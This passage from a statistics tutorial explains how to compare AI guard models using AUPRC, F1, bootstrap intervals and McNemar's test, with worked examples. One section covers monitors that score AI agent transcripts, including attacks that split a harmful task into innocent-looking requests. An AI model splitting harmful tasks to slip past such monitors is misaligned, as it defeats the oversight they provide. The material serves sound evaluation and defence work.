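If A's AUPRC came from a paper that used the third estimator and B's from one that used the second, A would appear to lead by 0.012. The comparison requires the same estimator for both guards, and the safest approach is to recompute both AUPRCs from the stored scores with the same program.

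In *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (2013), Boyd, Eng and Page tested eight estimators on simulated data, where they knew the true area. They recommend average precision, the trapezoid through every point (which they call the lower trapezoid), or an interpolated estimator based on the median precision at each recall. An estimator built from the convex hull of the ROC curve still overestimated the area with 10,000 examples.

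### Where a guard's scores come from

A generative guard's score is usually the probability of its verdict token, such as "unsafe", at the position where the verdict appears. Converting the difference between the two labels' logits into a probability preserves the order of the rows in theory, but rounding can produce ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. That corresponds to a logit difference of just over 6, so a confident guard could give hundreds of rows the same score. Storing the logit difference avoids this problem, although the logits may themselves be coarse, since bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart.

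Ties also arise when a script saves probabilities to two decimals or when a prompt asks the model to rate harm from 0 to 10. The step-wise formula adds all rows with the same score at once, but some code breaks ties by file order. If the file lists harmful rows first, this inflates AUPRC more for the guard with more ties.

In the extreme case, a guard returns only a label. A program can still compute an AUPRC from verdicts entered as scores of 1 and 0, but the value depends on the method. On the 1,000 rows of the running example, guard A flags 160 of the 200 harmful rows and 40 of the 800 benign ones. The step-wise formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while joining the points with straight lines, starting from precision 1, gives 0.82. Breaking ties by file order gives 0.96 if the harmful rows come first and 0.52 if the benign rows do.

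The last two figures are also the highest and lowest AUPRC that a scoring guard with these verdicts could have. So A's verdicts are compatible with both excellent and poor ranking, and none of the four numbers measures how well A ranks. If one of two guards returns only labels, the researcher should use F1 or accuracy to compare their verdicts instead.

If a guard writes an explanation before its verdict, the probability of "unsafe" depends on the explanation it happened to write. Decoding settings can also change the AUPRC of a model that writes no explanation. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, fine-tuned language models to predict dementia from health records. For models trained to output only the label, the average AUPRC was about 0.53 when the model always took the most probable token, but 0.394 under top-p sampling,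 which draws from the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability, at a temperature of 0.1. These were not guard models, but the difference of about 0.14 is larger than most published gaps between guards. A comparison should therefore fix and report the decoding settings.

### The share of harmful rows

Precision at any threshold depends on the share of harmful rows. If π is that share, R is recall and F is the fraction of benign rows that the guard flags, then

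precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

R and F describe how the guard treats each class, and they stay the same if a benchmark's builders add more benign prompts of the same kind. Precision falls, and so does AUPRC. Deltas change as well. Suppose every benign row in the eight-row set becomes ten benign rows at the same place in both rankings, or every harmful row becomes ten harmful ones:

| Harmful rows | Benign rows | Share harmful | Guard A | Guard B | Delta |
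|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 86% | 0.954 | 0.961 | +0.007 |
| 3 | 5 | 38% | 0.722 | 0.810 | +0.087 |
| 3 | 50 | 6% | 0.419 | 0.690 | +0.271 |

Each guard separates harmful from benign equally well in all three rows of the table, yet the largest delta is nearly forty times the smallest. A lead of 0.01 on a benchmark of mostly attacks could reflect a bigger difference in ranking ability than a lead of 0.05 on a benchmark that resembles ordinary traffic. Averaging AUPRC deltas over benchmarks with different shares of harmful rows mixes these scales, and the benchmarks where harmful rows are rare may dominate the average.

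A researcher who knows the share of harmful prompts in deployment can compute both AUPRCs at that share by weighting the benign rows. To go from 20% harmful to 1%, each benign row gets a weight of 24.75, which can be passed to scikit-learn's function through its "sample_weight" argument. The interval for the reweighted delta may be very wide, because the weights add no information and, at 1% harmful, a few benign rows near the top of the ranking can determine most of the result.

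### What widens or distorts the interval

The number of harmful rows affects the interval most. In the eight-row set, redrawing the three harmful rows while keeping the benign ones fixed gives 27 equally likely samples. Across these, the delta ranges from −0.071 to +0.250 and is negative in 7. Precision is especially unstable at the top of the ranking because few rows determine it there. If A had ranked b1 above h1, its AUPRC would have been 0.556 instead of 0.722.

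Adding benign rows does little to solve this. A benchmark with 30 harmful prompts out of 10,000 has plenty of data on false alarms, but its AUPRC is still an average of only 30 precision values.

If the bootstrap draws from all rows together, the share of harmful rows varies between resamples. A larger share tends to raise both guards' AUPRCs, and much of this shared change cancels in the delta, but some remains because the delta also depends on the share. Boyd and colleagues recommend resampling within classes, which keeps the share fixed. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) instead treats the number of positives as random when deriving a large-sample variance for average precision. As with accuracy, the choice depends on how the benchmark was built.

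AUPRC scores near 1 distort the interval in a different way. Suppose a test set has 20 harmful and 80 benign rows, guard B ranks them perfectly, and guard A makes one mistake by placing a single benign row above the lowest harmful one. A's AUPRC is 0.998. About 59% of bootstrap resamples drawn within classes omit at least one of those two rows, which makes A's AUPRC exactly 1. The delta (B minus A) is zero in those resamples and positive in the rest, so the percentile interval starts at exactly zero. B's AUPRC is 1 in every resample, so B's own interval has zero width, even though 20 harmful rows can't establish that B is perfect.

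### How AUPRC intervals performed in simulations

Boyd and colleagues also tested four ways of building a 95% interval for one classifier's AUPRC. The four methods were a percentile bootstrap with 1,000 resamples, an interval from ten-fold cross-validation, and two formulas that need no resampling. They drew positive and negative scores from known distributions, using 200 to 10,000 examples, 10% of them positive, and repeated each setting 10,000 times.

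The first formula, the binomial interval, treats the AUPRC as if it were a proportion of the n positive examples:

AUPRC ± 1.96 × √(AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC) / n)

The second, the logit interval, works on a transformed scale. It computes

log(AUPRC / (1 − AUPRC)) ± 1.96 / √(n × AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC))

and converts both ends back, so they always fall between 0 and 1. With an AUPRC of 0.90 and 200 harmful rows, the binomial interval runs from 0.858 to 0.942 and the logit interval from 0.850 to 0.935. With only 20 harmful rows, the binomial interval runs from 0.77 to an impossible 1.03, and the logit interval from 0.68 to 0.97. The number of benign rows appears in neither formula.

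The intervals from both formulas covered the true value at least 95% of the time. Bootstrap coverage tended to be below 95%, but rose toward it as the data grew. Cross-validation did worse, and in some settings its coverage was still too low with 10,000 examples.

The bootstrap fell short because its intervals were sometimes too narrow and also slightly in the wrong place. A resample contains only about two-thirds as many distinct rows as the original set, and AUPRC estimates are more biased on smaller sets, usually upwards. With 200 examples there were only 20 positives, too few for the resamples to be representative.

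Each of the two formulas describes a single classifier, so neither gives an interval for the difference between two guards. Suppose two guards have AUPRCs of 0.90 and 0.88 on the same 200 harmful rows. Combining their binomial intervals as if they were independent gives an interval of 0.02 ± 0.06 for the difference. This may be much too wide, because it ignores the covariance between the two estimates. The paired bootstrap includes that covariance. Some of its bias probably cancels when both guards' estimates shift in the same direction, but Boyd and colleagues did not simulate differences, so they did not test how often a paired interval covers the true difference. With a few dozen harmful rows, it is safer to assume that the paired interval is somewhat too narrow.

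MedCalc reports a BCa interval for the difference between two AUPRCs and labels the difference significant if the interval excludes zero. Before relying on this or similar software, a researcher should check that it draws the same rows for both guards in each bootstrap resample.

### A full recipe from radiology

Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, published a complete procedure for AUPRC deltas. They compared models that detect findings and medical tubes in chest x-rays, treating each finding or type of tube as a separate yes-or-no task. Each model had three training runs with different random seeds. For every task, they did the following:

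1. Draw 500 resamples of the test set, keeping the number of positives and negatives fixed.
2. On each resample, compute the AUPRC of every training run of both models.
3. Average the AUPRCs over the runs of each model and store the difference between the two averages.
4. Report the mean of the stored differences with a 95% percentile interval.

For an overall comparison, they then pooled the stored differences from all tasks and took the mean and percentiles of the pool.

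The first three steps also work well for guard models. Averaging over seeds keeps one lucky training run from deciding the comparison, but the procedure doesn't resample the seeds, so the interval covers only variation in the test rows. Ilse and colleagues average the runs' AUPRCs rather than their scores. This matters because averaging the scores first would measure an ensemble, which often ranks rows better than a typical single run. In the fourth step, the delta on the original test set would be a better estimate to report than the mean delta across the resamples.

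The pooling step does not give a confidence interval for the mean delta. The pool has the right center, but its spread has two parts:

variance of the pool = mean of the tasks' sampling variances + variance of the deltas between tasks

For K independent tasks, the sampling variance of the mean delta is

variance of the mean = sum of the tasks' sampling variances / K²

Averaging deltas over tasks reduces the random error. Pooling them doesn't, and it also adds the real differences between tasks, which more test data won't remove. Suppose guard B leads guard A by 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on four separate benchmarks, and each delta has a standard error of 0.01. The mean delta is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005, so its 95% interval is about 0.010 to 0.030. The middle 95% of the pooled bootstrap deltas runs from about −0.007 to +0.053, which includes zero, so pooling would make a clear average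 lead on these benchmarks look undecided. Even if the four true deltas were identical, the pooled interval would be twice as wide as the interval for the mean.

The x-ray results show the same effect. Ilse and colleagues further trained MedImageInsight on x-rays and their reports. Its AUPRC rose on all 20 findings tasks, by between 1.0 points for fluid around the lungs and 6.7 points for rib fractures, averaging about 2.5. Each task supplies 5% of the pool, so the pooled interval would run from about 1.0 to 6.7 however large the test set was. That interval describes the range of gains across tasks, not the uncertainty in their average.

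Pooling can also hide a real average difference. On the 11 tube tasks, Ilse and colleagues report that none of their three training methods was significantly better than the others in average AUPRC. With the full training data, the version of MedImageInsight that also learned from tube labels beat RAD-DINO by 0.1 to 0.5 points on six types of tube, but trailed it by 1.1 points on aortic balloon pumps. That one task supplies about 9% of the pooled differences. If at least a third of those are negative, the pooled interval includes zero regardless of the results on the other ten tasks. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that the methods perform equally well on average.

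The fix is to compute the delta on every task in each repetition, average the deltas, and store only the average. The percentiles of the stored averages give an interval for the mean delta on those tasks. Rows should be drawn separately for each benchmark. If several tasks label the same rows, as in the x-ray data, each repetition should use the same drawn rows for all of them, because a hard set of rows may affect several tasks at once.

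Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, compared models on five chest x-ray labels with between 36 and 144 positive cases each. They resampled patients 2,000 times, using the same sampled patients for both models. One model's AUPRC, averaged over the five labels, was 0.0289 higher than the baseline's, with an interval of 0.0095 to 0.0413. The model's own AUPRC was 0.260, with an interval of 0.217 to 0.321, more than three times as wide as the interval for the difference. The interval for the difference extends 0.019 below the estimate and 0.012 above it.

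## Intervals for a difference in F1

An F1 score describes a guard's verdicts at one threshold, so an interval for a difference in F1 depends on which rows are in the test set and how the researcher picked the threshold. If the verdicts are fixed, it depends only on the rows, and a few lines of arithmetic give the standard error.

### How much one row moves F1

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If we added 9,000 easy benign prompts to the running example's test set and both guards let them all through, accuracy would rise from 92% to 99.2% for A and from 93% to 99.3% for B. B's lead would shrink from one point to 0.1 points, but the F1 scores would stay at 0.800 and 0.811.

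Let D be the denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, and suppose one more row joins the test set. A true positive raises both the numerator and D by 2. A false positive or a false negative raises only D, by 1. F1 then changes by these amounts:

true positive: +2(1 − F1) / (D + 2)

false positive or false negative: −F1 / (D + 1)

true negative: 0

On a test set of reasonable size, the added 2 and 1 hardly matter, so a row's influence on F1 is about 2(1 − F1)/D, −F1/D or 0. Bowyer and colleagues derive the same expressions with the delta method, which uses calculus to convert the variances of the counts into a variance for F1.

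For guard A, D is 400, so each true positive adds 0.001 and each error subtracts 0.002. For guard B, D is 370, so each true positive adds 0.00102 and each error subtracts 0.00219. A guard's influences always sum to zero over the test set (for A, 160 × 0.001 − 80 × 0.002 = 0), so the variance of its F1 is the sum of their squares. For A this is 160 × 0.001² + 80 × 0.002² = 0.00048, which gives a standard error of 0.0219, compared with 0.0222 for B. The system-level intervals are 0.757 to 0.843 for A and 0.767 to 0.854 for B.

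For delta, one subtracts A's influence from B's on each row:

| Rows | Number | Influence on delta |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, both right | 135 | +0.00002 |
| Harmful, only A right | 25 | −0.00319 |
| Harmful, only B right | 15 | +0.00302 |
| Harmful, both wrong | 25 | −0.00019 |
| Benign, both right | 755 | 0 |
| Benign, only A right | 5 | −0.00219 |
| Benign, only B right | 25 | +0.00200 |
| Benign, both wrong | 15 | −0.00019 |

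The squares, each multiplied by its number of rows, add up to 0.000517. The paired standard error is therefore 0.023, and the 95% interval for the delta of +0.011 runs from about −0.034 to +0.055. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 0.031 and an interval from −0.050 to +0.072.

Nearly all of the variance comes from the 70 discordant rows, and three-quarters of it comes from the 40 harmful ones. The 9,000 easy prompts would have no influence, so they wouldn't narrow this interval. The standard error is almost three times the accuracy delta's standard error of 0.0084, although the two deltas are about the same size. A tighter interval for F1 requires more harmful rows, or benign rows hard enough to cause false alarms.

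A paired bootstrap gives almost the same interval here, and it is easier to extend to tuned thresholds and to averages over benchmarks. Resampling rows separately within each class changes the standard error only from 0.0227 to 0.0226.

Most published formulas give an interval for a single guard's F1, not for a difference between two guards. One approach uses the Jaccard index, J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is the proportion of true positives among the rows that are not true negatives. Since F1 = 2J / (1 + J), any interval for a proportion can be converted into one for F1. For guard A, J is 160/240, and the standard Wilson interval converts to 0.754 to 0.839. In *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) compared four analytical methods and found that their two Wilson-based methods had better coverage and length than the two existing ones.

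*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (Hsu, Liu and Shyr, 2026) provides intervals, tests and sample-size calculations for a difference in F1 on a shared dataset, but it assumes that the two classifiers' predictions are independent. Two guards tend to fail on the same rows, so in the running example this assumption would make the interval about a third too wide.

### Where the threshold comes from

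The simplest rule is to take the guard's native verdict, the word it generates. A researcher who has scores can instead apply a fixed threshold of 0.5. The two rules agree if the score is based only on the relative probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". Otherwise they can disagree. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.45, "safe" 0.40, and other words the rest. Its verdict is "unsafe", but the raw probability of "unsafe" is below the threshold. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", so the researcher must decide how to count it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts half of that label's probability as unsafe.

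When a guard model uses its native verdict or a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the threshold doesn't depend on the data, so the interval only has to account for variation in the test rows, as the intervals above do.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 can still put a guard at a disadvantage. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, varied the threshold for three models. The F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B peaked near a threshold of 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, while the F1 of Gemma-3-it 27B, a general model not fine-tuned as a guard, barely changed. In Su and colleagues' dementia experiments, one prompting method never produced a score above 0.35. It predicted no cases at a threshold of 0.5, so its F1 would be zero however well it ranked the patients.

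The best threshold for F1 is never above 0.5 if the scores are calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance of harm. D equals the number of flagged rows plus the number of harmful rows, so flagging one more row always adds 1 to D. If the row is harmful with probability s, flagging it adds 2s to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises only if 2s is greater than F1, and the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. A calibrated guard's F1 would therefore peak at a threshold of 0.1 only if its best F1 were about 0.2.

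Guards are often uncalibrated, so researchers tune the threshold on validation data, which are labeled rows outside the test set. *Gate AI* (2026), a security evaluation, picks the threshold that maximizes F1 while flagging at most 1% of benign rows. It chooses the threshold using out-of-fold predictions, where each row's score comes from a model trained without that row, and applies the same threshold to every dataset. It also measures how much the threshold would change if it were set separately for each data source at the same false-alarm rate, a useful check of whether a threshold transfers between sources.

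Which rows to resample depends on the claim. To compare two guards at the thresholds already chosen, resampling the test rows is enough. A claim about how the guards would compare after any team tunes them on a few hundred rows needs a wider interval. For that claim, the bootstrap must also resample the validation rows, retune both guards each time, and score them on resampled test rows.

Both guards also need the same tuning. *Baszta* (2026) presents a Polish classifier that assigns prompts to harm categories. Its headline results compare the tuned Baszta with the released version of a rival, Sójka. The researchers also tuned both on the same 187 rows and compared them on 333 others with 2,000 paired resamples. Baszta still led by 0.026 in micro F1, which pools the counts from all categories, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.049. It no longer had a clear lead in macro F1, the average over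 categories. The interval treats the tuned thresholds as fixed, so it doesn't show how much the lead would vary with another 187 tuning rows.

### Tuning on the test rows

Tuning a threshold on the test rows inflates F1 because it tends to pick the threshold that was luckiest on those rows. Suppose two thresholds both give a guard a true F1 of 0.80, and their estimates each have a standard error of 0.022 and a correlation of 0.8. Each estimate is unbiased, but the larger of the two averages about 0.806. That excess is about half of B's lead over A, even though it comes from choosing between only two thresholds.

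Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show how bad it can get with a guard whose scores are pure noise. If 1% of rows are harmful, such a guard does best by flagging everything, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. In a test set of 1,000 rows with 10 harmful ones, there is a 1% chance that the highest-scoring row is harmful. If it is, a threshold that flags only that row has an F1 of 2/11, or 0.18. The search would select this threshold, although on new data it would flag almost nothing and have an F1 close to zero. At this share of harmful rows, such a fluke can beat the correct threshold on test sets of up to about 10,000 rows.

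The inflation doesn't necessarily cancel in delta. The threshold search inflates F1 for a guard with fine-grained scores, but a guard that returns only labels has no threshold to tune.

If the researcher did tune on the test rows, the bootstrap should at least repeat the threshold search for both guards in every resample. Otherwise the interval treats the chosen thresholds as fixed in advance. Repeating the search adds this variation but does not remove the bias, because each resample still scores its threshold on the rows used to choose it. To address the bias, the researcher can tune on half of the rows, score the other half, and then swap the halves. Another option is to tune on each resample and score the rows it left out, about a third of the test set.

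### A search repeated in 2,000 resamples

Pramod and colleagues repeat the threshold search in each resample, but for metrics other than F1. They test monitors that read transcripts of AI agents and score messages for suspicion from 1 to 10. Their metrics include recall and interval credit, which is the share of harmful transcripts in which the monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carries out the harmful goal. For each metric, they report the best value at any threshold that flags at most 10% of the benign evaluation transcripts.

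Pramod and colleagues draw harmful and benign transcripts separately, use the same draws for every monitor, and select the thresholds anew in each of 2,000 resamples. One monitor, which sees only the current message, had a recall of 0.784 on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In 12% of its resamples, no threshold kept false alarms within the 10% limit. They count recall in these resamples as zero, as it would be for a monitor that flags nothing. The lower end of the 95% interval is the 2.5th percentile of the resamples, so it is 0.000.

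The 12% is about what we would expect from chance. At the threshold that gave a recall of 0.784, the monitor flagged 8.6% of the 525 benign transcripts, or about 45. These transcripts apparently already had the highest possible score, so no stricter threshold was available. A resample exceeds the limit if it contains more than 52 of them, which happens about 12% of the time.

The lower bound of zero arises because the monitor only just meets the limit, and another sample of benign transcripts could push it over. It isn't evidence that the monitor might catch almost no attacks. Leaving out the failed resamples would hide how close the monitor is to the limit. Shahid and Iqbal reject any resample in which a label has only one class, which makes sense when the metric is undefined, but here the failure is a property of the monitor. A clearer report would give the share of failed resamples next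 to an interval computed from the rest.

Pramod and colleagues also measured how much their results depend on choosing thresholds on the evaluation transcripts. They redrew a separate calibration set 500 times and set each threshold at the score that 10% of the set's benign transcripts exceed. For monitors built on Gemma 4, recall on these attacks stayed the same on average, but interval credit fell by 0.12. One ranking also reversed. A monitor that reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's latest action had scored 0.433 against the single-message monitor's 0.334, but with the calibrated thresholds it scored 0.260 against 0.327.

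They attribute the drop to the different rule for choosing a threshold, not to overfitting. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, so the lowest permitted threshold always gives the best recall. Interval credit can rise or fall as the threshold changes, so choosing the threshold that maximizes it will give a higher score than choosing one by a rule that doesn't take it into account. F1 can also rise or fall with the threshold, so a comparison of F1 scores is similarly sensitive to the rule.

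### A guard that flags everything

Suppose a share p of n rows is harmful and a guard flags every row. It has pn true positives, (1 − p)n false positives and no misses, so

F1 = 2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p)

The F1 from flagging every row is a natural baseline, because it's the best expected F1 that a guard with useless scores can reach. If a share p of the n rows is positive, flagging c rows at random gives an expected F1 of 2pc / (pn + c), which rises until c equals n. Tuning the threshold for F1 can therefore make a weak guard flag everything. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classification with rare positives, checks for tuned thresholds that flag every row of the validation data.

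The next table gives the baseline at four values of p, along with the F1 that guards A and B would have if their recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same:

| Share harmful | Flags everything | Guard A | Guard B | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.237 | 0.355 | +0.118 |
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.800 | 0.811 | +0.011 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.845 | −0.020 |
| 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.888 | 0.856 | −0.031 |

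Guard B has the higher F1 when fewer than about 26% of rows are harmful, and guard A has the higher F1 above that. When 95% of rows are harmful, flagging every row scores higher than either guard. That baseline is only 0.026 below a perfect score, so a difference of 0.01 between two guards near the top would be large. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* reports an F1 of 0.984 for PromptGuard, which is what flagging every row would score on a set that is 97% harmful.

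Baszta's test set has the same problem. Of its 333 rows, 322 belong to the category "crime". Labeling every row as crime and nothing else gives a micro F1 of 0.910, compared with 0.903 for Sójka and 0.929 for Baszta. The interval for Baszta's lead over Sójka excludes zero, but Sójka scores lower than this trivial rule and Baszta only slightly higher.

Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate instead of F1, because misuse is much rarer in deployment than in a benchmark built to study it. F1 on such a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. A guard comparison that uses F1 should also report each guard's recall and false-alarm rate, so that readers can recompute F1 for their own share of harmful prompts.

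### Micro, macro and benchmark-averaged F1

Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all categories or benchmarks and computes one F1 from the totals, so common categories and large benchmarks dominate it. Macro F1 computes an F1 for each category or class and averages them. Benchmark-averaged F1, usually the main result in guard papers, averages the F1 for the harmful class over several test sets.

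In macro F1 over the two classes "harmful" and "benign", true negatives count because they are the true positives of the benign class. Guard A's F1 on that class is 0.950 and B's is 0.957, so their macro F1 scores are 0.875 and 0.884. Micro F1 over both classes equals accuracy. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that some researchers compute macro F1 by averaging precision and recall over the classes first and then taking the harmonic mean. With that definition, B's score is 0.886 and A's is unchanged. The two definitions can rank classifiers differently. Across 1,000 random classification tasks with 95% of the data in one class, the rank correlation between them was 0.69.

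Macro F1 also gives rare categories more weight than it seems to. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels, one that applies to half of the examples and one to a tenth. A classifier that assigns both labels to everything has a macro F1 of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the common label would raise this to 0.59, and on the rare label to 0.83. When they tuned thresholds for macro F1 on biomedical abstracts with 26,853 possible labels, the system assigned several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the documents. A guard with dozens of harm categories could likewise flag everything in categories where its scores are uninformative.

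The bootstrap for macro F1 and benchmark-averaged F1 works as it does for an average AUPRC delta. Each resample uses the same drawn rows for every category of one test set, and separate draws for each benchmark. Micro F1 over benchmarks also needs separate draws, but the researcher adds up the counts across benchmarks before computing one F1 per guard.

A rare category may have no harmful rows in some resamples, and its F1 is undefined if the guard also flags nothing there. The researcher should decide in advance whether to count an undefined F1 as 0, count it as 1, or leave out the category, and should apply the same rule to both guards.

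The formula for the variance of a mean AUPRC delta also applies to F1. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 over six benchmarks was 0.08 points higher than WildGuard's. If each benchmark's delta had the running example's standard error of 2.3 points, the standard error of the average delta would be 0.9 points, more than ten times the reported lead.

*OSGuard* gives intervals for both accuracy and macro F1 over its three labels. GPT 5.1 leads DeAction by 0.06 ± 0.06 in macro F1. The accuracy interval for this pair clearly includes zero, but the lower end of the macro F1 interval is so close to zero that two decimals aren't enough to tell whether the interval includes it.

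### When AUPRC and F1 point in opposite directions

On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B beats LLaDA-Guard in AUPRC but loses to it in F1. The two results are compatible, and the eight-row example shows two ways in which this can happen:

Guard A: h1 b1 h2 b2 b3 h3 b4 b5

Guard B: h1 h2 b1 b2 b3 b4 h3 b5

B's AUPRC is 0.810 and A's is 0.722. Suppose B's scores run low, so that at a threshold of 0.5 B flags only h1, while A flags its first three rows. B's F1 is then 0.500 and A's is 0.667. Lowering B's threshold to include h2 would raise its F1 to 0.800, which is higher than A's F1 at any threshold. B ranks the rows better, but its threshold is poorly placed. Tuning the threshold on validation data would probably fix this.

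The other cause is that the precision-recall curves cross. If an operator wants high recall and sets each guard to flag six rows, A catches all three harmful rows and has an F1 of 0.667, while B catches two and has an F1 of 0.444. B's lead in AUPRC comes from the top of its ranking, which doesn't help at this threshold. Tuning B for F1 would move it back to flagging two rows, but it would still miss one harmful row.

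To find out which cause applies, the researcher can tune both guards' thresholds on the same validation rows and recompute the F1 delta on the test rows. If its sign now matches the AUPRC delta's, the threshold was probably the problem. If it doesn't, the precision-recall curves may cross, and plotting them will show where. The researcher can compute both deltas from the same bootstrap resamples. With enough data, one interval may lie entirely above zero and the other entirely below it.

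Which difference matters more depends on the deployment. An application that uses only the guard's native verdict should compare guards by F1 at that verdict, since it can't benefit from a better ranking. A team that can read the scores and has labeled traffic to tune on should compare the guards at tuned thresholds. AUPRC is more useful for choosing a guard before the team knows what threshold or false alarm rate the application will need.

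## McNemar's test on matched rows

McNemar's test checks whether one of two guards at fixed thresholds is right more often than the other, using only two counts from the table of matched rows. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gave formulas for judging a difference between two correlated proportions, such as the accuracies of two guards that label the same rows.

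### Why only the discordant rows count

Let n_A be the number of rows that only guard A classifies correctly, and n_B the number that only guard B does. In the running example, n_A is 30 and n_B is 40. Both guards are right on 890 of the other rows and wrong on 40. The 890 rows add the same amount to both accuracies and the 40 add nothing to either, so they cancel:

delta = (n_B − n_A) / n

Suppose the two guards are equally accurate in the population. A new row is then as likely to be one that only A gets right as one that only B gets right. If the rows are independent, the number of discordant rows that favor B behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin, where m = n_A + n_B:

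P(k of the m rows favor B) = C(m, k) / 2^m

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k rows out of m. In 70 fair coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30, in either direction, comes up 28% of the time. The running example therefore gives no evidence that B is more accurate than A.

The total number of rows isn't used in this calculation and affects only the size of the difference. A split of 40 to 30 gives a difference of one percentage point on 1,000 rows and 0.01 points on 100,000.

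### Four versions of the p-value

The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. If k is the smaller of n_A and n_B, then

exact p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2^m

and p is 1 if the two counts are equal. The chi-squared version, also called the asymptotic version, replaces the sum with a normal approximation:

χ² = (n_B − n_A)² / m

Values above 3.84 correspond to p < 0.05. The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring, which brings its p-value close to the exact one:

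χ² = (|n_B − n_A| − 1)² / m

The mid-p version starts from the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split:

mid-p = exact p − C(m, k) / 2^m

This is equivalent to counting only half of that probability on each side. If the two counts are equal, mid-p is 1 minus half the probability of that split. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses mid-p for fewer than 20 discordant items, but the formula in its appendix subtracts only half the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value, so its values are too high.

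The traditional advice is to use the chi-squared version for large samples and the exact version for small ones. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked this advice in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 matched pairs. The two proportions were truly equal in every setting, so a test at the 5% level should be significant at most 5% of the time. They also computed how many pairs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 percentage points.

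| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.30% | 5.37% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.90% | 3.57% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | 43 |

The exact version is too conservative because a small number of discordant rows allows only a few p-values, and the largest one below 0.05 may be far below it. With five discordant rows, for example, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.0625. The averages in the table are low partly because the settings include many proportions near 0 or 1.

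Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p in any situation, along with an exact unconditional test that also uses the concordant rows but is much harder to compute. They accept the chi-squared version if a false-positive rate that is often slightly above 5% is tolerable, and they advise against reporting the exact and continuity-corrected versions. That last advice goes a little far, since only the exact tests guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and some users need that guarantee. For most guard comparisons, mid-p is the better default. The versions converge slowly as discordant rows accumulate. With 400 discordant rows, a split with a mid-p of 0.050 still has an exact p of about 0.056.

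### A split of 17 to 6

Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026), in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, had 19 models read 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms and choose one of five medical specialties for each. Gemini was right on 90.3% of the descriptions and Grok on 88.3%. Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17 descriptions, and the reverse was true on 6, so McNemar's test gives an exact p of 0.035 and a mid-p of 0.023.

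A single row makes a large difference here, since a split of 16 to 6 would give an exact p of 0.053. Fagerland and colleagues use a cancer study with the same split as an example, and its mid-p is 0.035.

Ali and colleagues tested four pairs of models on the same rows, so they applied Holm's correction for multiple tests. The p-value for Gemini against Grok was the second-smallest of the four, so the correction multiplied it by three, raising it from 0.035 to 0.104. Their table lists the difference as not significant. But they also ran a paired bootstrap with 5,000 resamples, and its 95% interval for the difference was +0.004 to +0.039, which excludes zero.

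The two procedures are consistent, since both favor Gemini at the 5% level before the correction. Ali and colleagues explain that they corrected only the p-value. Holm's method compares this p-value with 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so the matching interval has a confidence level of 98.3% instead of 95%. Under the normal approximation, that interval runs from about −0.001 to +0.041, which includes zero. The data lean towards Gemini, but not strongly enough to remain significant after correction for three or four comparisons.

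### The running example, whole and by class

The next table gives the p-values for guards A and B, first on all rows and then separately for harmful and benign rows.

| | All rows | Harmful rows | Benign rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Only B right | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Chi-squared p | 0.232 | 0.114 | 0.0003 |
| Continuity-corrected p | 0.282 | 0.155 | 0.0005 |
| Exact p | 0.282 | 0.154 | 0.0003 |
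| Mid-p | 0.235 | 0.117 | 0.0002 |

Every version of the test gives a p-value above 0.2 on all rows together, but B is clearly better on the benign rows. This doesn't show in the overall result because the test counts a missed attack and a false alarm as the same kind of error. B's net loss of 10 harmful rows partly offsets its net gain of 20 benign ones, leaving a difference of 10 among 70 discordant rows.

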